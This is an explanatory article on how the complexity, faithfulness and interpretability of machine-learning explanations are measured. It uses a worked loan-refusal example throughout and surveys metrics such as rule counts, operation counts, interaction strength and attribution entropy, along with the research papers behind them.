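# How to measure explanation complexity and interpretability

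## What can be measured about an explanation or a model

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to past data. It turns an input into an output, such as a patient's record into a diagnosis or a loan application into a yes or a no. Each input variable, such as income, is called a feature. Many models combine their features using thousands or millions of learned numbers, and nobody can follow by eye how they produce a given output. Explainable AI tries to help by producing explanations, which are anything shown to a person to account for a model or one of its outputs. An explanation may be a list of scores, a rule, a sentence or a heatmap over an image. Researchers have proposed several hundred metrics for grading explanations and models, and they measure quite different things. An example small enough to check by hand helps to distinguish them.

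### One refusal, explained three ways

Suppose a lender's model compares each applicant with a reference applicant and adds or subtracts points for every difference. The lender grants the loan if the total is −10 or higher. The applicant below scores −16, so the lender refuses the loan.

| Feature | Applicant | Reference | One point for every | Points | Attribution share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
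| Income | £30,000 | £50,000 | £2,500 | −8 | 1/2 |
| Debt | £12,000 | £4,000 | £2,000 | −4 | 1/4 |
| Years in job | 2 | 6 | 2 years | −2 | 1/8 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | 1 payment | −1 | 1/16 |
| Savings | £1,000 | £3,000 | £2,000 | −1 | 1/16 |

The points are a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each feature a score for its part in the output. Dividing the absolute value of each score by the sum of the absolute values (16) gives the attribution shares, which add up to 1. The shares depend on the choice of reference. If the reference applicant earned £35,000, income would lower this applicant's score by only 2 points and its share would drop to 1/5, while debt would have the largest share, 2/5. The lender would still make the same decision in every case if it adjusted the pass mark to match.

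The rule "Refuse anyone who earns £30,000 or less and owes £12,000 or more" can explain the same refusal. An applicant who meets both conditions loses at least 12 points, so the rule gives the same result as the model for every such applicant whose other three features add fewer than 2 points.

A counterfactual is a changed input for which the model gives a different label. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as explanations for people affected by automated decisions. Their own example fits this applicant, who is refused a loan at an income of £30,000 but would get one at £45,000. Ideally, the change is the smallest that works. Paying off the whole £12,000 of debt would also bring the total to exactly −10, and whether that is a smaller change than earning £15,000 more a year depends on how one measures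 distance. Wachter and colleagues leave that measure open. They suggest that several different counterfactuals may help more than the single nearest one, and that it matters which variables a person can alter.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Chen, Subhash and colleagues, 2022) sorts most explanations into functions that produce their own output (such as a rule), feature attributions, and examples from the data. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) counts counterfactuals as examples and adds explanations in natural language or in terms of concepts, such as a visual pattern rather than single pixels.

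### Complexity is not faithfulness

If the lender replaces the points table with a neural network that has a million learned numbers, the model becomes far more complex. The complexity of the explanation, which is how much a reader has to take in, can stay the same, because the lender can still provide five scores or one counterfactual. But the explanation's faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the model does, may well change.

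An explanation can be as simple as possible and still be false. "We refused you because your savings are low" mentions only one feature, the fewest an explanation can mention. But raising the applicant's savings to the reference level only lifts the total from −16 to −15, and the lender still refuses. It is even easier to make the mistake of reading the counterfactual as a general rule: "We refuse everyone who earns less than £45,000." That rule is false too, because somebody who earns £30,000 and matches the reference applicant in everything else scores −8 and gets the loan.

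*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes the tests that researchers use for faithfulness. If an explanation can produce outputs itself, as a rule can, researchers can count how often it agrees with the model. If the £45,000 rule gave the model's answer for 83 of 100 applicants, its fidelity would be 83%. For attributions, researchers use erasure tests, in which they remove the high-scoring features to see whether the output changes, or keep only those features to see whether it stays the same. Setting this applicant's income to the reference value raises the total to −8, which means a loan, so the refusal did depend on income. Keeping the income and setting the other four features to their reference values also gives −8, so low income alone would not have led to refusal, whereas income and debt together (−12) would. Tests of this sort assume that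 each feature contributes independently of the others, which is true by construction for a sum of points but not guaranteed for a neural network.

Faithfulness also differs from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. In their view, people cannot assess faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Better performance on a task doesn't show that explanations are faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would learn when to trust the model and would perform better, even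 though none of the heatmaps would be faithful. Because an explanation is an approximation and loses information by definition, Jacovi and Goldberg ask for degrees of faithfulness, for particular tasks or regions of the input, rather than perfect faithfulness.

In the user study *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), correct explanations did not ensure that participants could predict an AI's decisions. Some participants who predicted well still described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

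### Entropy and simulatability

Two concepts come up again and again when researchers try to put a number on complexity. Entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced, measures how evenly a probability distribution is spread. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

A fair coin has two outcomes with probability 1/2 each, so its entropy is 1 bit. A biased coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right and an observer learns less from the toss. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. If the formula uses the natural logarithm instead of the logarithm to base 2, the unit is the nat, and the fair coin has an entropy of about 0.69 nats. The formula can also be applied to attribution shares, which are not probabilities but are never negative and add up to 1. The result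 describes how evenly the scores are spread over the features.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable in the strict sense if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the output in reasonable time. The points table easily meets this definition. Lipton adds that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the work needed to produce a single output. These can differ greatly in a decision tree. A full tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions contains 1,023 questions, but any one applicant answers only ten. Lipton concludes that no class of model is intrinsically interpretable, a point many papers still ignore. A linear model with very many features, or an unwieldy list of rules, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He concedes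 that "reasonable time" is subjective, though the limits of human cognition confine the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude.

There is no standard way to measure simulatability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) counted people's correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, while earlier work measured the gap between people's estimates and a linear model's true output. Other studies use a proxy instead of testing people. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, used a limit on the depth of decision trees.

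Lipton distinguishes being able to redo a calculation from knowing what its parts mean, a property he calls decomposability. In his view, even the weights of a linear model are fragile. The weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes features for old age, infancy or weak immunity. He also warns that explanations added after training may end up plausible but misleading if developers tune them to satisfy the people who ask for them.

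### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. This definition does not include a way to measure interpretability, but they distinguish three levels of evidence for it.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real people doing real tasks. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the explanation, and the experimenter checks whether they catch more errors. For the loan model, loan officers would work with actual files. An important baseline is how much explanations written by other people help. This level directly tests whether the system serves its purpose, but it is slow and expensive.

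Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can do it. They may choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what change to the input would alter it.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It uses a proxy for human understanding, such as the number of features or the depth of a tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate once someone has validated the class of models, or the quantity under study, with people. They also allow proxies where a method is still immature or where experiments on people would be unethical. Anyone who calls a two-feature explanation of the refusal more interpretable than a five-feature one because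 it has fewer features relies on evidence that readers do better with two. A proxy may also fail to compare models built from different units. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how one would rank a model that uses few features against one that uses few prototypes, when a single prototype can hold far more information than a single feature.

### No agreed measure

Most published work has not met that condition. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability and found that 128, or 0.7%, included some form of human study. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to answer fixed questions about 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. About 11% included user studies, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and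 only 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve. These percentages are rough, since the language model agreed with the researchers' own reading on 88% of just 25 spot checks. Evaluations in deployed tasks with domain experts are also rare, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), although they often bear most directly on decisions.

The vocabulary is not settled either. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) reports that "interpretability" usually refers to understanding how a model works as a whole, and "explainability" to explanations of models that are themselves incomprehensible. Jacovi and Goldberg use the two words interchangeably, and *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) finds that both usages are still current. The names of measures are also inconsistent. Chen and colleagues point out that what one paper calls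 "robustness" another calls "stability", and that two formulas for "compactness" may differ. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), who compared eleven surveys of the subject in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, recommend distinguishing a property, such as faithfulness, from the metrics used to measure it, because several metrics can target one property and disagree. Of the 34 practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 44.1% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a difficulty.

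The review by Dembinsky and colleagues is the broadest attempt to organize the metrics. Researchers tend to introduce a metric alongside a new explanation method and without a common vocabulary, so a keyword search would have missed most of them. The reviewers therefore searched three databases for surveys, most recently in January 2025, and then followed the references. They considered 1,459 publications, screened 866 in full, and found 362 that introduced a metric or a variant of one. Of these, 317 came from the references, 39 from a manual search, and only 6 from the 673 articles found in the databases. The reviewers merged the more than 400 metrics in these publications into 41 groups by similarity of method. All 41 groups are functionally grounded, because the review excluded evaluation with people.

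Dembinsky and colleagues file each group under one or more of seven aims, and three of these need care.

- **Parsimony** is the aim of keeping an explanation concise. Its most common measure, with 51 publications, is size: the number of rules, the depth of a tree, the number of features above a threshold, the entropy of the scores, even the file size in bytes. Overlap between rules belongs here too, and so does minimality, which asks how little a counterfactual changes.
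- **Coverage** asks whether every input, or every possible output, gets an explanation at all. The two-condition loan rule covers little, since it offers nothing to a refused applicant who earns £60,000. The word does not refer to the share of importance that the top-ranked features hold.
- **Fidelity** combines correctness with completeness, so an explanation must not misstate the model's reasons or leave out important ones. Eighteen groups target it directly and three more in part.

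An explanation can score well on one aim and still reveal little about the model. The reviewers' examples are a heatmap that highlights an entire image, which is complete, and an explanation that names the same concept for every input, which is as parsimonious and consistent as possible. Few of the metrics come with a threshold for a good score, and *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) reports that several studies that tested widely used metrics found many of them unreliable.

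### Whose understanding, of what, for which task

Because there is no agreed measure, anyone measuring an explanation must first decide, among other things, whose understanding to consider. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks", and a reader's experience affects what they can treat as one chunk. A clinician may understand "neurological disorder" as a single chunk where a layperson needs the list of diseases, so the same text can contain more chunks for the layperson.

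Another choice is whether the reader should understand a single decision or the whole model. The five scores in the table explain one refusal. They do not show how the lender treats applicants in general, so a measure of their simplicity cannot support a claim about the whole model.

How much complexity is acceptable depends on the task. Wachter and colleagues list three reasons a person affected by a decision may want an explanation: to understand the decision, to contest it, or to learn what to change for a better result next time. Chen and colleagues contrast a loan applicant with a hospital that has to decide whether a warning system for cardiac arrest is ready for use. The applicant needs a short, reliable explanation, so that someone who pays off a debt because of it does get the loan. The hospital needs a much more complete account of the model, and its staff can spend hours studying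 it.

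## Counting what a reader has to take in

The simplest measures of complexity count the parts of a model or an explanation. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016) lists three counts that researchers often use as stand-ins for comprehensibility: the leaves of a decision tree, the conditions in a set of rules and the connections in a neural network. These counts are easy to compute and reproduce, but they depend heavily on how somebody writes the model down.

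### Rules, trees and coefficients

Suppose the lender replaces its points table with a list of rules and applies the first one that fits the applicant:

1. If the applicant has missed three or more payments, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if income is £30,000 or less and debt is £12,000 or more, refuse.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant has spent less than a year in the job and has savings below £1,000, refuse.
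4. Otherwise, grant the loan.

The list has three rules and a default, with five conditions (also called predicates) in total and at most two per rule. A decision tree that makes the same decision for every possible applicant needs seven yes-or-no questions. Rule 2 doesn't apply to applicants who earn more than £30,000 or owe less than £12,000. The tree handles these two cases on different branches, so it has to ask both of rule 3's questions on each branch. The tree has eight leaves (the end points where it gives an answer) and a depth of five (the largest number of questions any applicant has to answer). The difference between five conditions and seven questions comes only from the notation, since the decisions are the same.

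For linear models, the usual count is the number of non-zero coefficients, which is five for the points table. How features are coded affects this count too. A feature such as region, with ten possible values, usually enters a linear model as nine yes-or-no variables, so one fact about the applicant can take up nine coefficients.

Counts like these can rank two trees or two linear models, but they can't rank a tree against a linear model, because leaves can't be converted into coefficients. The online catalogue of metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, includes one count that works for any explanation, the file size in bytes. It rests on the assumption that sparser explanations compress better. File size is also a less direct measure of what a reader has to take in, because the reader never sees the bytes.

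### The conditions behind one prediction

Lipton's point that a large tree may need only a few questions for any one output also applies to rules. In *Improving the Interpretability of Classification Rules Discovered by an Ant Colony Algorithm*, Otero and Freitas (2016) object that the total size of a rule-based model ignores how the model uses its rules to reach a prediction. They instead propose the prediction-explanation size, which is the average number of conditions the model evaluates to classify a test case.

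In an ordered list, they add up the conditions of the rule that fires and of every rule before it, because a later rule applies only when the earlier ones don't. For example, if the first rule classifies everything with feathers as a bird, the second can classify everything with two legs as a human. Read on its own, the second rule would also cover birds. In the lender's list, rule 2 refuses the applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £12,000, so the explanation has a size of 1 + 2 = 3. For anyone who gets the loan, the size is 5.

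In an unordered set, each rule applies independently of the others, and several may fit the same case. Otero and Freitas count only the best fitting rule's conditions if the model follows that rule alone, and the conditions of all the fitting rules if the model combines them. They give the example of a patient from a dermatology dataset whom three models assign to the same class. The ordered list uses 10 conditions, the combined rules use 12, and the single best rule uses 3.

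The version that follows the best rule had the smallest prediction-explanation size on 29 of 32 datasets, and the best average rank for accuracy among the nine methods compared. On a dataset of credit applicants, its explanations averaged 2.72 conditions, compared with 13.25 when all matching rules contributed and 235.32 for the rival algorithm BioHEL.

However, the measure favours this version because it leaves out some of the reader's work. To check that the three-condition rule is the best one that fits, a reader must look at other rules too. For ordered lists, the measure overcounts, because it includes every condition in a rule even though a reader can dismiss the rule as soon as one condition fails. If every rule has three conditions and the second rule fires, the size is 6, although four checks may be enough. Repeated tests also inflate the count. A path that tests whether income is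 below £50,000 and later whether it is below £30,000 contains two conditions, but the second makes the first redundant.

A very small number of conditions can also mean that a model has little to explain. On a medical dataset, the algorithm JRip averaged 0.40 conditions, the lowest of all nine methods, and Otero and Freitas count this as the best result for the dataset. But every real rule has at least one condition, so for at least 60% of the patients JRip must have produced a list containing only the default answer.

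### Cognitive chunks in a formula

Counting conditions treats every condition as equally hard to take in. Doshi-Velez and Kim's cognitive chunks, the basic units in which a reader understands an explanation, are meant to come closer to the reader's actual effort. Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, built a score from them. They start from 1/N, where N is the number of chunks, so that a single chunk gives the best score. They then separate the chunks that go into the model from those that appear in the explanation, and add a term for interaction:

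E = w₁/Nᵢ + w₂/Nₒ + w₃(1 − I)

Nᵢ is the number of input chunks, Nₒ is the number of output chunks (those in the explanation) and I is the strength of the interaction between features, from 0 to 1. The weights add up to 1 and are equal by default. A model with one input, one output chunk and no interaction scores 1.

The reciprocals make the score strangely insensitive to large numbers. Take an explanation with three output chunks and an interaction of 0.2. With ten inputs and equal weights,

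E = (1/10 + 1/3 + 0.8)/3 ≈ 0.411.

With a hundred inputs, E ≈ 0.381. The ninety additional inputs lower the score by 0.03, and reducing the interaction from 0.20 to 0.11 would offset that. Even a million inputs would leave the score at about 0.378. At low counts, going from one output chunk to two lowers the score by 0.167.

The formula doesn't fix the weights, and they can decide which explanation scores higher. Suppose two explanations both have ten inputs, but one has three output chunks and an interaction of 0.5, while the other has ten output chunks and an interaction of 0.1. With equal weights, the longer explanation scores higher, 0.367 to 0.311. If the output chunks get a weight of 0.6 and the other two terms 0.2 each, the shorter one scores higher, 0.32 to 0.26. Islam and colleagues suggest that different fields, such as healthcare and finance, may need different weights, but they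 don't propose a way to find them. That would require observing how much each term hinders readers.

They justify counting chunks with the claim that people can usually process seven, plus or minus two, pieces of information. The number comes from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller about the limits of immediate memory and of people's ability to tell stimuli apart. But a reader with a written list of reasons doesn't have to memorize it, and Miller stressed that people can learn to pack more into each chunk. The formula also doesn't use the number. If seven or nine chunks were a limit, the score should drop sharply around there, but going from seven output chunks to nine lowers the score by only about 0.01.

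Islam and colleagues tried the score on models that predict mortgage bankruptcy. The original data had 30 features. They selected seven based on the "five C's" that lenders traditionally consider (character, capital, capacity, collateral and cycle), then combined these into five features, one for each C, by adding up related values weighted by correlation. The score was 0.170 with the original features, 0.254 with the seven selected features and 0.272 with the five constructed ones. The interaction term accounts for 0.148 of the first score, because 30 inputs and 30 outputs contribute very little. The constructed features score best mainly because the explanation now has five parts. Whether "character" is a single chunk depends on whether the reader knows what went into it, and no readers took part in the experiment.

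### Counting operations

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) looked for a count that would apply to different kinds of model, then tested it on people. Their runtime operation count is the number of arithmetic and logical operations a computer performs to turn one input into an output. They meant it as a proxy for the work a person would do to complete the same calculation in their head or with a calculator.

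They illustrate the operation count with two inputs to the same decision tree. One passes through five branches and takes 17 operations, and the other passes through ten and takes 32. At each branch, the program looks up a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf and makes a comparison. The leaf adds one more look-up and one more check, so a path with d branches takes 3d + 2 operations. For trees, the operation count therefore depends only on the length of the path. Some of these operations require no human effort, because a person looking at a diagram can see where the leaves are.

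For the user study, Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people through the online platform Prolific. They analysed the answers of the 930 who solved a simple addition and confirmed that they had tried. Each participant saw a decision tree, a logistic regression (which adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability) and a small neural network. The two to five features were letters with numbers attached, so that nobody could use prior knowledge of the subject. Participants saw the tree as a diagram. For the other models, they filled in a worksheet that set out the multiplications and additions step by step.

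Participants first worked out the model's yes-or-no answer. The experimenters then changed one feature slightly and asked for the new answer. Participants could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for new ones. Guessing would give the right answer half the time on each task, and so would assuming that the small change made no difference.

| Model | Original input right | Changed input right | Both right |
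|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Random guessing would get both answers right about 25% of the time. On the changed input, participants' results for the neural network were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

People took longer on all the tasks as the operation count rose, most clearly for the original input. Some participants spent more than half an hour on a neural network. According to the abstract, accuracy fell as operations increased, but the trend was clear only for decision trees. Lage and colleagues had also found that more complex sets of rules slowed people down without clearly affecting their accuracy.

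Slack and colleagues offer several reasons why no trend appeared for the other two kinds of model, logistic regression and neural networks. Their operation counts covered a narrower range, and some participants may not have understood the worksheets. The count for these models is also the same for every input, so each dataset supplies only one value. The counts for the two kinds of model did not overlap, so it is impossible to tell whether the networks were harder because they took more operations or because they were networks. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations, but they were not tested on a tree that large.

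In a shorter workshop version, Slack and colleagues suggest that the operation count could make it possible to assess other types of model without a user study, but the results don't yet support that. Where accuracy clearly followed the count, the count was equivalent to path length, which is easier to obtain. To compare trees, regressions and networks by operation count, a tree and a network with the same count would need to be about equally hard, and the study contains no such pair.

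### Measuring a black box from outside

Operation counts also become useless for large models, because nobody will work through a million multiplications. In *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019) measure the shape of the function a model computes and ignore its internal operations. Their three measures require only feeding the model inputs and reading its outputs, so they can be used to compare a neural network with a tree.

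The number of features a model uses can be estimated by testing each feature separately. The test replaces the feature's value in a sample of cases with different values from the data, and counts the feature as used if any prediction changes. Molnar and colleagues checked this procedure on decision trees that used one, two or four features. With samples of 10 cases, the estimate was off by 0.28 features on average; with 500 cases, it was always right. The test can still miss a feature that matters only in rare cases. It also counts a feature that shifts the output by a millionth the same as one that decides it, which is one reason other measures are based on how importance is spread across features.

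The other two measures require splitting the function into parts:

prediction = average prediction + main effect of each feature + remainder.

A main effect is a curve that shows how the prediction changes on average as one feature changes. Molnar and colleagues estimate it with accumulated local effects. They cut the feature's range into short intervals. For the cases in each interval, they move the feature from the lower end to the upper end and average the change in the prediction. They add up these average changes from left to right to get the curve, then shift it so that its mean is zero. The remainder is the part of the prediction that the average prediction and the main effects don't reproduce. It consists of interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

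Interaction strength is the size of that remainder relative to the variation in the predictions:

interaction strength = sum of (prediction − average − main effects)² / sum of (prediction − average)².

A value of zero means that the main effects reproduce the model exactly. For example, a model might be f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, with independent inputs distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. The slope of f in the direction of x₁ is 1 + x₂. Because x₂ averages zero, the average slope is 1 and the main effect of x₁ is x₁. Likewise, the main effect of x₂ is x₂. The average prediction is zero, so the remainder is x₁x₂. Each main effect has variance 1/3, and the remainder has variance 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The three parts are uncorrelated, so the variance of f is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/9 = 7/9, and the interaction strength is (1/9)/(7/9) = 1/7.

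Even when the interaction strength is only 1/7, the effect of x₁ can depend heavily on x₂. If x₂ is −1, then f is −1 whatever the value of x₁. If x₂ is 1, then f = 2x₁ + 1, and x₁ has twice its average effect. Interaction strength also depends on the data. If the inputs range from 0 to 1 instead, the same formula has an interaction strength of only 1/55, because the main effects now account for more of the product. Anyone who reports an interaction strength should therefore also report the data used to calculate it.

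Main-effect complexity measures how bent the curves are. The procedure approximates each curve with straight segments, adding segments until they explain a set share of the curve's variance. Molnar and colleagues set this share at 95%. The procedure then flattens segments where the approximation still explains that share without their slope. The curve's complexity is the number of segments plus the number of non-zero slopes, minus one. A straight line gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, a single step between two flat levels gets 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, and a V shape gets 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. The model's complexity is the average over its features, with more weight on features that have larger main effects. In the example above, both main effects are straight lines, so the complexity is 1.

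The 95% threshold affects how many segments are counted. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, two straight segments explain 93.75% of the variance of the parabola x². That would be enough at a 90% threshold, but at 95% the procedure adds a third. Molnar and colleagues chose 95% because the resulting approximations looked good to them.

They computed the measures for seven kinds of model on four datasets. On data about bike rentals, even a random forest, which combines many trees and can represent strong interactions, had an interaction strength of only 0.06. An additive model, which has no interactions, had a squared error 13% higher than the forest's. On data about superconductors, the random forest's interaction strength was 0.25, and the additive model's squared error was more than twice the forest's. On data about abalone, a type of sea snail, a support vector machine and a random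 forest were equally accurate. The support vector machine had an interaction strength of 0.12 and straight main effects, while the forest had an interaction strength of 0.30 and a main-effect complexity of 1.7, so one could choose the simpler function without losing accuracy.

The abalone results also show roughly how much error the estimates contain. A small tree that used only one feature had an estimated interaction strength of 0.02, although the true value is zero because a single feature has nothing to interact with. The same tree had a main-effect complexity of 3.0, against 1.0 for a linear model with eight features. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that the measures describe the function and ignore its structure, so a short tree can be rated as complex. Interaction strength also does not distinguish interactions between two features from those between five.

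The argument for keeping the three numbers low is that the model can then be explained better afterwards. A plot of a feature's average effect represents individual cases less well as interactions grow, as Molnar and colleagues show with three models trained on simulated data. The number of features limits how long a complete explanation has to be. With 11 features, there are 2,047 possible main effects and interactions. These are good reasons to expect readers to benefit, but Molnar and colleagues did not test this with readers.

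### Trading complexity against accuracy

A simpler model often predicts less well, so a developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up. One way is to combine accuracy and simplicity into a single score, but the developer must then choose weights, as in the formula of Islam and colleagues. Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, recommend postponing the decision until a computer has searched many models for those that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other model found is better in one respect without being worse in another. A person then chooses among these. Sometimes a fixed limit is more suitable. Karl and colleagues give the example of banks that must use fully interpretable types of model to satisfy regulators, and so exclude all other types before the search begins.

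Molnar and colleagues ran such a search for models that predict the quality of 4,870 white wines, on a scale from 0 to 10, from properties such as alcohol and residual sugar. They minimized the prediction error and all three complexity measures at once. After 500 rounds they had 27 models, of which they present these four:

| Model | Average error | Features used | Interaction strength | Main-effect complexity |
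|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, up to 8 levels | 0.41 | 11 | 0.64 | 4.2 |
| Boosted trees, up to 3 levels | 0.52 | 11 | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| Support vector machine | 0.58 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Single decision tree | 0.59 | 4 | 0.2 | 2 |

Boosted trees are sums of many trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Requiring every feature to have a constant effect, independent of the others, raises the average error from 0.41 to 0.58 points. The single tree has almost the same error and uses only four features, but it allows some interaction between them. The search cannot determine which of these two models is easier to understand.

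*Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Schneider, Bischl and Thomas, 2023) replaces two of the three measures with plain counts. It uses the share of features the model uses, the share of feature pairs that interact, and the share of features whose effect is not monotone. An effect is monotone if raising the feature's value never lowers the prediction, or never raises it. Lenders often require monotone effects, since an applicant should not lose a loan by earning more.

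For x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, with both features between −1 and 1, the only pair interacts, so the share of interacting pairs is 100%, whereas the interaction strength is 1/7. Both effects are monotone because the slopes 1 + x₂ and 1 + x₁ are never negative. If A interacts with B and B with C, Schneider and colleagues also count A and C as interacting, which penalizes interactions between three or more features.

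Monotonicity is difficult to verify from outside the model, so in practice the count of non-monotone features is based on the training settings. A feature counts as monotone only if the learning algorithm was required to keep its effect monotone. An ordinary boosted-tree model is trained without this requirement, so all of its features count as non-monotone, even if most of their effects go in one direction.

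In one of their examples, models predict high-ozone days from 72 features. They measure performance by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen high-ozone day above a randomly chosen other day. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The first two models below come from their search. The last two, a linear model that can set weights to zero and a set of ordinary boosted trees, were tuned for performance alone.

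| Model | AUC | Features used | Interacting pairs | Non-monotone features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model from the search | 0.878 | 5 | 0% | 1 |
| Best model from the search | 0.906 | 31 | 14.8% | 31 |
| Linear model | 0.894 | 57 | 0% | 0 |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 0.915 | 72 | 100% | 72 |

The search found a five-feature model that loses less than 0.04 compared with the full model. The linear model does better and has no interactions or non-monotone effects, but it uses 57 features.

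Schneider and colleagues ran the search on 20 datasets. In 40% of the runs, it found a model at least as good as the ordinary boosted trees in every respect and better in at least one. It did the same against random forests in 81% of the runs. The set-up partly explains these results, since nobody had tuned the competitors to be simple and the counting rule for monotonicity worked against them. Schneider and colleagues also caution that a model with low counts can still be complex, and that experts in the field must check whether the selected features and their permitted interactions make sense. This check matters more when the counts are optimized, because the search can lower them in ways that don't help the reader.

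### Meaning, layout and the reader's knowledge

If the lender renamed "missed payments" to "V17", the refused applicant would understand much less, but every count in this section would stay the same. None of the counts measures Lipton's decomposability, the property that each part of a model has a meaning of its own. A count can even improve as meaning becomes harder to recover. Among the features constructed from the five C's, a single number for "character" shortens the explanation, but an applicant cannot tell from it which entry in their record to correct.

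Layout also matters. Islam and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Huysmans and colleagues presented classification models as decision tables, trees or rules. People answered most accurately, quickly and confidently with the tables, and also found them easiest to use. The study by Slack and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Using a worksheet, participants calculated the output of a neural network almost as reliably as that of a logistic regression (60% against 64%, a difference that could be due to chance), although the network took more operations. Slack and colleagues suspect this is because the worksheets were similar. When participants had to anticipate a change without blanks to fill in, the gap widened to 54% against 62%. An operation count does not measure how much the layout helps the reader.

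What readers know and want to find out can matter more than a model's size. Otero and Freitas point to applications in which users found larger models more comprehensible than smaller ones because the larger models contained more informative attributes. They also cite one case in which users considered a model with 41 rules too large to analyse, and another in which a user worked through 29,050 rules and picked out 220 interesting ones.

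## Entropy and other measures of how spread out an explanation is

A count of features gives income and savings in the lender's points table equal weight, although the applicant loses eight times as many points for income as for savings. Measures of spread use each feature's share of the total attribution. They give a low complexity when one feature has nearly all the importance, even if the explanation also lists fifty others with tiny scores.

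### The entropy of the shares

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define the complexity of a feature attribution as the entropy of its shares. For the lender's refusal, with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16, the complexity is

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/16 × 4 + 1/16 × 4 = 1.875 bits.

Entropy is 0, its minimum, when one feature has the whole score. For five features, it reaches its maximum of log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits when all the shares are equal.

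Suppose somebody picks one of the applicant's 16 lost points at random, and you have to find out which feature it belongs to by asking yes-or-no questions, starting with "Is it income?" and going down the table. You will need 1.875 questions on average, the same as the number of bits. But a refused applicant has no such task, so an explanation with more bits doesn't necessarily take more effort to read. The bits also don't measure how uncertain a particular reader is about the model. Other researchers use conditional entropy for that.

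Bhatt and colleagues justify the measure by arguing that people can't process much information at once, so an explanation that uses every feature may be too difficult to understand even if it is faithful. This is a reason to prefer few features, but it would support a count of features or any other measure of spread equally well.

The entropy also depends on choices made in calculating the scores. Lowering the reference applicant's income to £35,000 raises the entropy to 2.12 bits, even if none of the lender's decisions change. Taking absolute values discards the direction of each effect. If the applicant's savings counted in their favour, the entropy would be the same, although a reader would then have to weigh reasons for and against.

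Anyone who publishes an entropy should state its unit. The formula of Bhatt and colleagues uses the natural logarithm, which gives 1.30 nats for the loan. They report an average complexity of 1.36 ± 0.36 for the Iris flower dataset, which has four features and therefore a maximum of 1.39 nats. If 0.36 is a standard deviation, it is too large to be in nats, because values between 0 and 1.39 that average 1.36 have a standard deviation of about 0.2 at most. In bits, the maximum would be 2 and both figures would be possible.

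### Normalized entropy, the Gini index and thresholds

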